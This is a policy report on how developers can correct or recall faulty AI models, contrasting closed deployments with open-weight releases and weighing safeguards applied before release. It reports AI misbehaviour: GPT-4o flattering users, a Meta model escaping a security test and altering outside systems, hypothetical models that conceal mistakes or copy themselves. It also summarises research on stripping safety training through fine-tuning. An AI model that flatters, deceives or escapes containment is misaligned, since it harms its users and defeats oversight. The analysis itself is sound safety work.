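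Some of what the users wanted would make an emergency correction harder. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the protesters discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. These concerns are reasonable when a company retires an old product, but a company that finds a dangerous fault may have to act the same day, as Anthropic did in June.

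### Closed weights on machines the developer does not run

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still lose the ability to switch it off. Apple and Google, for instance, install small closed models on phones so that some features work without a connection. To correct one, the company has to send an update and wait for each phone to install it, so a phone that stays offline keeps the faulty version.

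Business customers often reach a closed model through another company's cloud service. During the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models. A developer can usually get a correction to these customers if its partners cooperate. A milder case arose in 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with partner companies and the government to fix this.

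Corrections are harder to deliver to isolated government networks. Since March 2025 the US Department of Defense has used special models called Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contractual restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

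Anthropic answered that this was impossible. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) wrote that once Claude is running in the Pentagon's classified systems, the company cannot access the model, see what the Pentagon does with it, switch it off or change its behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) described this as having no "kill switch". Anthropic had good reason to say this, since it was accused of planning sabotage, but the government stopped disputing the point. On 17 March 2026 a senior Pentagon official had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation. The official's second declaration, a week later, omitted that claim, and the government's lawyers went on to argue that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

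In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic supplies models to the Pentagon. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the weights stay fixed. Anthropic cannot patch them like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. Anthropic cannot see users' prompts. A monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene.

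If Claude Gov began to flatter its users as GPT-4o did, Anthropic would probably learn of it only if the Pentagon noticed and reported it. Anthropic could then prepare a better version, but the Pentagon would decide whether and when to install it. The Pentagon could also switch the model off itself. This is a great advantage over open weights, because a known organisation holds the copies and can act on a warning.

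That organisation still has to trust the warning and the fix. The Pentagon later argued that an update from Anthropic might contain hidden sabotage. Lin found no evidence for this, but a genuine correction would also have to arrive as a new model from the same supplier, so a customer that suspects its supplier may delay the update it most needs. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

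Theft takes the weights out of the developer's control. A file as large as GLM-5.2's fits on one portable disk, and a thief who copies a closed model can run it for as long as they like. The developer may not know who has the copy, or even that one exists, so it may be unable to warn the holder about a fault. Rivals can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its open-weight model Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, some of Fable's abilities would survive in Kimi K3's weights, which nobody can recall, even though Anthropic can switch off Fable itself in an evening.

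### When there is no good version to go back to

A developer that controls every copy of a model can fix a fault by rolling back only if an earlier version lacks that fault. In Anthropic's tests, every older Claude model it tried could write the exploit code that had alarmed the government. If that behaviour had been dangerous, restoring any of those models would not have removed it. Anthropic's fix sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities. This would not correct a fault that both models share, but it makes sense if the task was routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, and the filter is meant to stop people from using Fable 5's greater skill for something worse.

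Successive versions often share a base model, training data and methods, so a fault from any of these is likely to be in all of them. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the worst of the flattery came from a recent change and users noticed it within days. A fault that stays hidden for longer is harder to roll back. Suppose a company releases a version every two months and discovers after a year that all six have the same fault. It may still have the weights of the last version without the fault, since storage is cheap, but its users would have to go back to a model that is a year old.

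Many users would refuse a rollback to a year-old model because they could get something better elsewhere. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes GLM-5.2 as the first open model to reach the level of Claude Opus 4.5 for coding agents, less than seven months after that model's release. At that pace, a closed model from a year ago would be weaker than current open-weight models. A company that rolled back that far could lose users to these open models, which nobody can roll back.

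For some users, going back even one version is dangerous. The security leaders who opposed the June order wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Attackers can use GLM-5.2 whatever a government or Anthropic decides, so a defender who returns to an older model may miss weaknesses that an attacker finds. Whoever orders a rollback has to weigh the suspected fault against this loss, which is more certain.

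The Pentagon faced a similar choice in March 2026. It had just called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet it gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. The US Office of Personnel Management, by contrast, had blocked Claude on the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. Lin took the Pentagon's stated fear to be a pretext, which would explain the long deadline. But the Pentagon also used Claude in its daily work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described Claude as extensively deployed for "mission-critical applications", including intelligence analysis, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the six months were meant to allow a "seamless transition" to another supplier.

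## What can be done about a faulty open-weight model after release?

The Pentagon can switch off its copies of Claude because it knows where they run. Nobody knows where all the copies of a model with public weights are running, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that these models come with "no undo button".

Z.ai, which publishes model weights and makes GLM-5.2, wrote a safety guide with Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation. In the guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that many safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. If a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after its weights are out, they write, the response has to come from everyone else who stores, runs or adapts it.

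### How the copies of gpt-oss-120b spread

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that people and programs had downloaded it 37.8 million times by 23 May 2026 from Hugging Face, the main site for model files. The next most popular model of similar size had 6.1 million downloads. gpt-oss-120b averaged about 130,000 downloads a day. At that rate, it would have been downloaded about 650,000 times in the roughly five days OpenAI needed to notice and reverse the GPT-4o update.

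The number of copies may be very different from the number of downloads. Lambert and Brand count every request for the model's files, so a test program that fetches the model each night adds 365 downloads a year. A company that downloads the model once and installs it on a thousand machines adds only one, and copies from other sites aren't counted. OpenAI cannot find out how many copies exist.

OpenAI loses control of each copy of the model that someone downloads. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer can no longer monitor such a copy, restrict it, update its safeguards or shut it down. OpenAI can still delete or replace the file on its own download page for people who haven't yet downloaded it.

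Mirrors, copies that other people put online, weaken that remaining control. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* records a user copying an entire model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, including its licence and documentation, to a separate page. People often make mirrors for harmless reasons, such as keeping a backup. But if Moonshot deleted its own page, the duplicate would stay online until its owner or Hugging Face removed it.

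Other people make compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. OpenAI itself compressed most of gpt-oss-120b to 4.25 bits per weight, and others can compress a model further for laptops. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes an IBM model with 18 direct descendants, 13 compressed and five fine-tuned. A compressed file differs from the original, so a site that searches for exact copies of a faulty file will miss it. The compressed version will usually still have the fault, because compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

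Fine-tuned descendants are even harder to correct. Suppose a hospital trains gpt-oss-120b on its own records and OpenAI then publishes a corrected version. The hospital's model stays the same until its staff repeat the training on the new weights and test the result, which takes time and requires the old data. If a second company has built on the hospital's model, it has to wait for the hospital to retrain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps removed from the original. If, for illustration, each owner had a 70% chance of retraining, a correction would reach 49% of models two steps away.

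The developer may not know which variants of the model have the fault, since fine-tuning can remove an old fault or add a new one. Researchers can sometimes infer which model a variant comes from, or mark the weights so that copies are recognisable. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

### Four attempts to withdraw a model

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which each person who downloads a file also passes it on. Meta sent takedown demands to websites, which could remove pages, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. Within days of the leak, a programmer published software that ran a compressed version of the model on a laptop. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version,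 Llama 2.

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights reposted them, as the licence allowed, and hosting companies went on selling access to the model. Anyone who wanted the model could still get it, even though Microsoft had acted much faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o and had no commercial reason to delay.

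In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, almost two years after its release. Runway gave no public explanation. Stanford researchers had earlier found images of child sexual abuse in the model's training data, and had recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards where they could. Users soon uploaded a copy to Hugging Face under a new account. Many people had also built on the model by then. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

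More recently, in the autumn of 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, and said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from the public. It did not withdraw the weights, so people could still run the model themselves. By May 2026, one small version of Gemma 3 had reached 36.5 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand.

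Nobody knows how many copies survived in these cases, because there is no central record of copies shared by torrent or stored on private disks. The withdrawals probably discouraged people who would not bother to look for a mirror, but they did not remove the model from anyone who already had it.

### Takedowns and corrected versions

A takedown works best in the first hours, before many people have the file, and with very large files, which fewer people keep. Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models as one of the main remaining means of control, but they note that when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the original restrictions on its use often disappear. A site that removes a faulty model therefore also has to look for modified versions, whose names may not mention the original.

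Deleting the page also removes one of the few places where people who have the model might see a warning. A developer may do better to keep the page, describe the fault there and replace the file. Many programs load a model by its name and check whether the file has changed, so they would fetch the corrected weights automatically unless someone has set them to use a particular version. These programs are the easiest to correct, and they also make some of the repeated requests that cause download counts to be so unreliable.

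Everyone else has to choose to update, and Lambert and Brand's figures suggest that many will not. Version 0.2 of a small model from the French company Mistral had 58.7 million downloads by May 2026, while version 0.3, released about five months after it, had 31.3 million. DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May 2025, four months after releasing it, but a year later the original had 24.8 million downloads and the update had 8.8 million. The older versions had a head start and more publicity, and neither update was an urgent repair, but a newer version does not automatically replace the older one, even when both are free.

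### Licences and legal recall

A developer could use the licence to require updates. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence included a clause asking users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. When Stability AI published version 2.0 in November 2022, many users stayed with 1.5 because they disliked the new version's results, partly because the company had filtered sexual images out of its training data. The clause was hard to enforce because the company could not see which version people were running.

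Most leading models have no such clause. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% use permissive licences, which allow almost any use. The most common is Apache 2.0, which also covers gpt-oss-120b. It grants its rights irrevocably, and the paper argues that this licence leaves no legal room for later limits on use. OpenAI publishes a usage policy with gpt-oss-120b, but by this reading the policy adds little that a court would enforce. A further 17.8% of the models have custom licences that forbid certain uses.

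A licence can require anyone who shares a model, or a modified version of it, to pass on the same or similar restrictions, as the one described in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) does. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that such licences have not yet been properly tested in court and may create a "false sense of security". Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use. A developer also has to write the terms before it knows what will go wrong. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) calls it virtually impossible for a contributor to know in advance what to allow and forbid.

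Even a perfect update clause would only let the developer sue holders who kept the faulty version, and the developer would have to find them first. The threat of a lawsuit might persuade a large company to comply, but it would do little to stop a hobbyist from running the faulty version on a laptop.

Governments can order a recall, but they need someone to send the order to. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

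For a centrally served model, this is a strong power, comparable to the US order that took Fable 5 offline. But the provider of an open-weight model cannot disable a copy on someone else's disk, however large the fine.

The Act may also leave nobody responsible for noticing the fault. It requires providers to track serious incidents if their models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At a peak rate of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per processor, this comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model, which is the most downloaded of its size, is therefore probably below the threshold, and OpenAI would not have to track serious incidents unless the Commission decided otherwise.

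### Can hosts replace central control?

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, by sending requests to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and charges for the answers. The host can switch them back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If ten hosts handled most of a model's use, the developer could reach most of that use by persuading ten companies, rather than finding millions of copies.

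Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good test of this idea because it is so large. On its Kimi website, the company announced K3 in July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the file takes up about 1.5 terabytes. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked processors to serve K3 efficiently, but the model can run on fewer. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two machines with eight processors each. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, lists a similar setup. Even this smaller setup requires data-centre equipment that few individuals own.

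At least ten outside companies offer K3, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Some may be resellers, which pass requests on to whoever runs the model, so a correction at the source also reaches their customers. But many host the model themselves, with their own processors and copies of the weights. Microsoft's customers could reach K3 through one of these hosts, Fireworks, within days of the release, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

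Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives it some influence over the larger hosts. Almost anyone may use, change and sell the model, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot wants to earn money from this clause, and was seeking up to 30% of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The public licence contains no duty to update and no clause that ends the permission, so only these private agreements could oblige a host to replace a faulty version within, say, 24 hours. In August the parties had not settled what usage data Moonshot would receive, 华尔街见闻 reports.

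It is hard to know how much open-weight use passes through hosts, because use on private machines goes unreported. The available figures show only that hosted use is large and growing. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts and developers, handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. These totals include closed models.

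Downloads also skew towards smaller models than hosted use does. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which can run on a good laptop. Among hosted models, two from DeepSeek, each with more than 600 billion weights, accounted for up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025. Hosts are therefore most useful as a control point for the largest models, which are also the most likely to matter for Carlsmith's argument, and least useful for the small models that people download most.

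Customers of hosts can also leave an old model quickly. Meta's Llama models had 37.4% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August, although the figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. Llama's total downloads were still the second highest of any family in March 2026. OpenRouter's customers left for better models rather than because of a fault, but their move suggests that a correction could spread through hosts in weeks or months even without an order to switch, since customers can sometimes change models by editing one line of code.

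Hosts may be less help than this suggests. They may not cooperate, as happened with WizardLM-2. A host that drops a popular model loses customers to one that keeps it. Hosts also operate under different governments. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Huawei announced support for the model on its own chips, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026). An American order might apply to Microsoft and Fireworks but not to a Chinese company using Huawei's chips.

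A developer would also find it hard to check that every host has installed a fix. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that services offering the "same" model differed from each other and changed over time, so the developer would have to test each one separately. This is feasible with ten hosts, and DigitalOcean already checked its K3 service against Moonshot's benchmarks before launch. But those checks tested whether the model worked properly, and a host has more reason to cooperate with them than with a withdrawal.

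Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier. The cloud marketplace Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* page offers versions compressed to roughly one or two bits per weight, which run on a single machine. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at one bit each and 700 at two. Such heavy compression usually makes a model worse, but it lets many more organisations run K3. Smaller models need even less hardware. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that ran a compressed GLM-5.2 privately on four processors. K3's licence does not require a separate agreement for purely internal use, so Moonshot might not know if a company ran K3 privately.

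These private copies can be close in capability to the best closed models. In early July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. Moonshot said that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models the company tested. K3's weights were public seven weeks after Anthropic first released Fable 5. Casper and colleagues had estimated that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. A shorter lag would give developers less time to learn from a closed model's faults before an open model catches up.

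Hosts can partly replace central control of a model like K3 if the developer signs the right contracts with them before anything goes wrong. Because gpt-oss-120b runs on one processor, people can use it without a host, so hosts can correct only the copies they serve.

### Who would install the fix?

Suppose there are 1,000,000 copies of a faulty open-weight model, and each month their holders replace 30% of the remaining copies. That leaves 700,000 after one month, about 118,000 after six months (1,000,000 × 0.7⁶) and about 14,000 after a year. In this invented example, correction is slow, but almost all the faulty copies are eventually replaced.

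Some holders are more likely to update than others, but the calculation assumes that every remaining holder is as likely to update as the first ones were. Some want the fix and will install it after testing it, while others prefer the faulty version. Others never hear of the fix, perhaps because the model is inside a product and they don't know which model it is, or because the person who set it up has left the company.

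Now suppose that 600,000 copies belong to people who want the fix and replace 60% of their remaining copies each month. Another 300,000 belong to people who never hear of it, and 5% of these disappear each month as old equipment goes out of use. The last 100,000 belong to people who keep the faulty version on purpose. In the first month, people replace or retire 375,000 copies, more than the 300,000 in the simpler example. But after six months about 323,000 faulty copies are left, nearly three times as many as in that example. After a year there are still about 262,000, and almost none of them belong to people who wanted the fix.

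A developer that watched only the first month would be too optimistic. Its next step should also depend on who still uses the old version. Better warnings would help people who haven't heard about the fault, and so would a rule requiring products to name the model they use, but neither would persuade people who like the old version to switch.

Some people want to keep a model even when its fault is well known. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the users who protested against its removal could have kept the model for good, including its tendency to flatter them. 凤凰网 reports that the founder of one AI company urged people to download K3 so that nobody could ever take it away from them. Some people therefore choose open weights precisely because nobody can withdraw them. Their wish to keep a model was reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown, and customers who depend on a model may share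 it.

### Why misalignment differs from misuse

The remaining copies matter most when the problem is deliberate misuse. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the people the fix is meant to stop will be among those who refuse it. They can also learn from a public warning which version to keep. One copy may be enough for them, so reducing the number of copies from a million to 118,000 does little to prevent misuse. They can also remove a model's safeguards themselves. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

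A misaligned model does something its holder does not want. A company whose model conceals mistakes in the accounts, for example, is harmed by the fault and has a strong reason to replace the model. The total harm also depends roughly on how much people use the faulty copies. If holders replace 88% of the copies and the remaining ones are used no more than average, about 88% of the harm stops. A slow and incomplete correction therefore helps much more against misalignment than against misuse.

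This advantage depends on the holder noticing and disliking the fault. Flattery is pleasant, and a false report can look like a true one, so a holder may see no reason to install an update. The advantage also depends on the harm staying proportional to the number of copies. In Carlsmith's hard case, where a system copies itself onto other people's computers, a single uncorrected copy could be enough to cause the harm, as with misuse.

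Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. They may be right that publishing weights does not make a model more likely to seek power. But they warn that a flaw in a widely used open model can cause failures in many products at once. If that flaw were power-seeking, a fix would help only where people chose to adopt it.

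## Can precautions before release, or openness itself, make up for the missing recall?

A developer loses full control of a model once it publishes the weights, so it has good reason to look for faults and limit possible harm before then. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist later changes, test how dangerous an attacker could make it, or offer it as a service for a while before publishing the weights. Supporters of open models argue that openness itself also helps, because anyone can examine a published model and repair it.

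These precautions have to go beyond the ordinary safeguard of training a model to refuse harmful requests. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the altered model then answered questions the original had refused. According to the newspaper's report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), people had used one free tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The tool's maker also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this a known technical challenge for all open models.

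Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has much less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. (This O'Brien is not the one who wrote *Deployment corrections*.) One model learned from all of the text and the others from filtered versions.

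The filter first searched the documents for technical terms taken from biology papers, and flagged the roughly 8% that contained enough of them. The strictest version of the filter dropped every flagged document. A milder version, which the team used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, a program trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. It kept the documents classified as ordinary. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

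The team then tested the models with exam questions on biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. They did as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects. The team also tried to teach them the missing material with further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

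O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large number, since an attacker who can manage 100 can probably manage many more. They think good training material may be the greater obstacle, because even the harmless dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models also answered well when the team supplied a relevant passage with each question, so an agent with a web browser might look up the dangerous information that was filtered out of its training data. No defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

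Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for them, but training several large models is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the technology company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, the method adds a small group of weights, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared weights learn from them only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge.

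They score the result by how much of its training an ordinary model of the same size needed to reach the same level. A score of 1 means the two models are equally good, and 0.6 means the ordinary model was as good after 60% of its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was switched on and 0.61 on one whose module was switched off. A model trained without the second topic scored 0.65 on it. The scores of 0.61 and 0.65 are well above zero because a model learns a lot about any kind of story from other stories.

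A larger experiment used web text, code, scientific papers and specialised material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In one version, the team removed the subject labels from half the training data, because real developers rarely have complete labels. Ordinary filtering then worked poorly, scoring 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, because the unlabelled papers passed through as general text. The modular model scored 0.60. The team tentatively suggests that once a module has specialised in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

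A developer could serve the full model to approved customers and delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. But the largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. The team tested the method against only a small amount of hostile retraining and does not know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. In July 2026 Roland and colleagues called the research preliminary and said Anthropic had not applied it to its production models.

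### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. They usually do this by simulating an attack during training and teaching the model to behave safely even after it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a version of this method called PATCHER, developed mainly at Tsinghua University.

PATCHER begins by making a copy of the model and training the copy on harmful answers for many steps. It then records how far each weight has moved. If θ stands for the original weights and δ for these movements, θ + δ is the model after the attack. The next stage adjusts θ to reduce

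α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L measures how badly a model reproduces a set of safe answers, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version counts. The aim is to find weights that give safe answers both before and after an attack. Simulating a long attack at every step would cost too much, so PATCHER uses the same δ for a number of steps before it calculates a new one.

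The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights. After hostile fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of the harmful requests in one test, while the PATCHER model complied with 18%. Three older defences did worse than ordinary safety training. But with a different set of harmful examples, PATCHER only lowered the rate from 76% to 71% on the same test. PATCHER's protection therefore depends heavily on what the attacker does.

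Independent tests of earlier defences are discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and found a way to make each one much more harmful while keeping most of its abilities. They also rebuilt seven published defences and found that none both withstood every attack and left the model useful. PATCHER appeared after this study. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

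Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best hope to make removing them a lot of work. That may still deter people with little time or skill, as a takedown does.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

If attackers can remove the safeguards, a developer should test the model without them. OpenAI did so before it published gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further, with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods.

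They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. To make it as capable as possible in biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, which it solved using a command line. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, they also compared them with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

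On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking practice barely helped. The model stayed below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

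They also checked a filter that OpenAI had used to roughly halve the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Even so, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues removed suspicious documents altogether and got a much stronger effect. Casper and colleagues infer that how well filtering works may depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much data they removed.

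The worst-case test is a good precaution because it measures the model an attacker would use. Its weakness is that it compares a new model with existing ones. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding software bugs. A new open model could now be far better at this than gpt-oss and still pass a test that measures only what it adds to existing models.

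OpenAI also set the standard for its own release, and its competitors did not have to follow it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The article calls for shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

No such standard could guarantee that a model is harmless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis on tests before release, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This limit matters more for open weights, because the developer cannot act on what it learns after release.

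### Releasing a model in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can first serve the model from its own machines, watch for unexpected behaviour, and publish only if the trial goes well. If the trial goes badly, the developer can still roll the model back or use any other remedy that works for a closed model. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases but list them among the field's open technical problems.

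The chance of finding a fault depends on how many people use the model during the trial. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations and one in 100 of the people who meet it report it, a trial with a million conversations would produce about ten cases and only about a 10% chance of even one report. With 100 million conversations, the developer could expect about ten reports. ChatGPT reaches that number easily, but a small company may not reach it in a year.

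The length of the trial matters too. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers for three days before it published the weights. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o after the update had reached all its users, even though flattery is easy to notice. Three days with far fewer users would probably not be enough to find a subtler fault.

Meta's plans for its Muse Spark models in the summer of 2026 came closer to a real staged release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Meta opened version 1.1 to customers as a closed model on 9 July and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. On 5 August Meta disclosed that version 1.1 had escaped from a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta knew about this behaviour while it could still change its plans for the weights. But the lessons from version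 1.1 would apply to version 1.2 only as far as the two behaved alike, so a trial is most informative if the developer then publishes the same weights it tested.

A company that spends six months on a trial may publish a model that its competitors have already overtaken. As long as each company decides alone how long to test, the most careful one is likely to lose customers to the others.

### Faults that nobody expected

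Most of these precautions are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they work best when the developer knows in advance what to prevent. A developer can remove virology papers from the training data because it can recognise them. Misalignment is harder to prevent this way. GPT-4o's flattery came largely from the way OpenAI scored the model's answers, so there was no obvious set of documents OpenAI could have deleted to avoid it.

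O'Brien and colleagues examined this limit with models that another research group had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. These models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence similarly in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. If this is right, filtering will do little to prevent deception or power-seeking, which are also tendencies.

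Filtering could still limit the damage, because a power-seeking system without knowledge of pathogens has one fewer dangerous option, at least until it looks the subject up. Similarly, deleting a module would correct a fault only if the fault depended on knowledge in that module. A habit such as concealing mistakes seems unlikely to be confined to one module, since a model can conceal mistakes in any subject.

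Tamper resistance could prevent some misalignment but make other misalignment harder to fix. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally damage its good behaviour. Training like PATCHER's might prevent some of this damage, but it also preserves whatever the developer counted as a safe answer. If those answers turned out to have a fault, such as a habit of reassuring people who are in real danger, outsiders might find the fault harder to remove.

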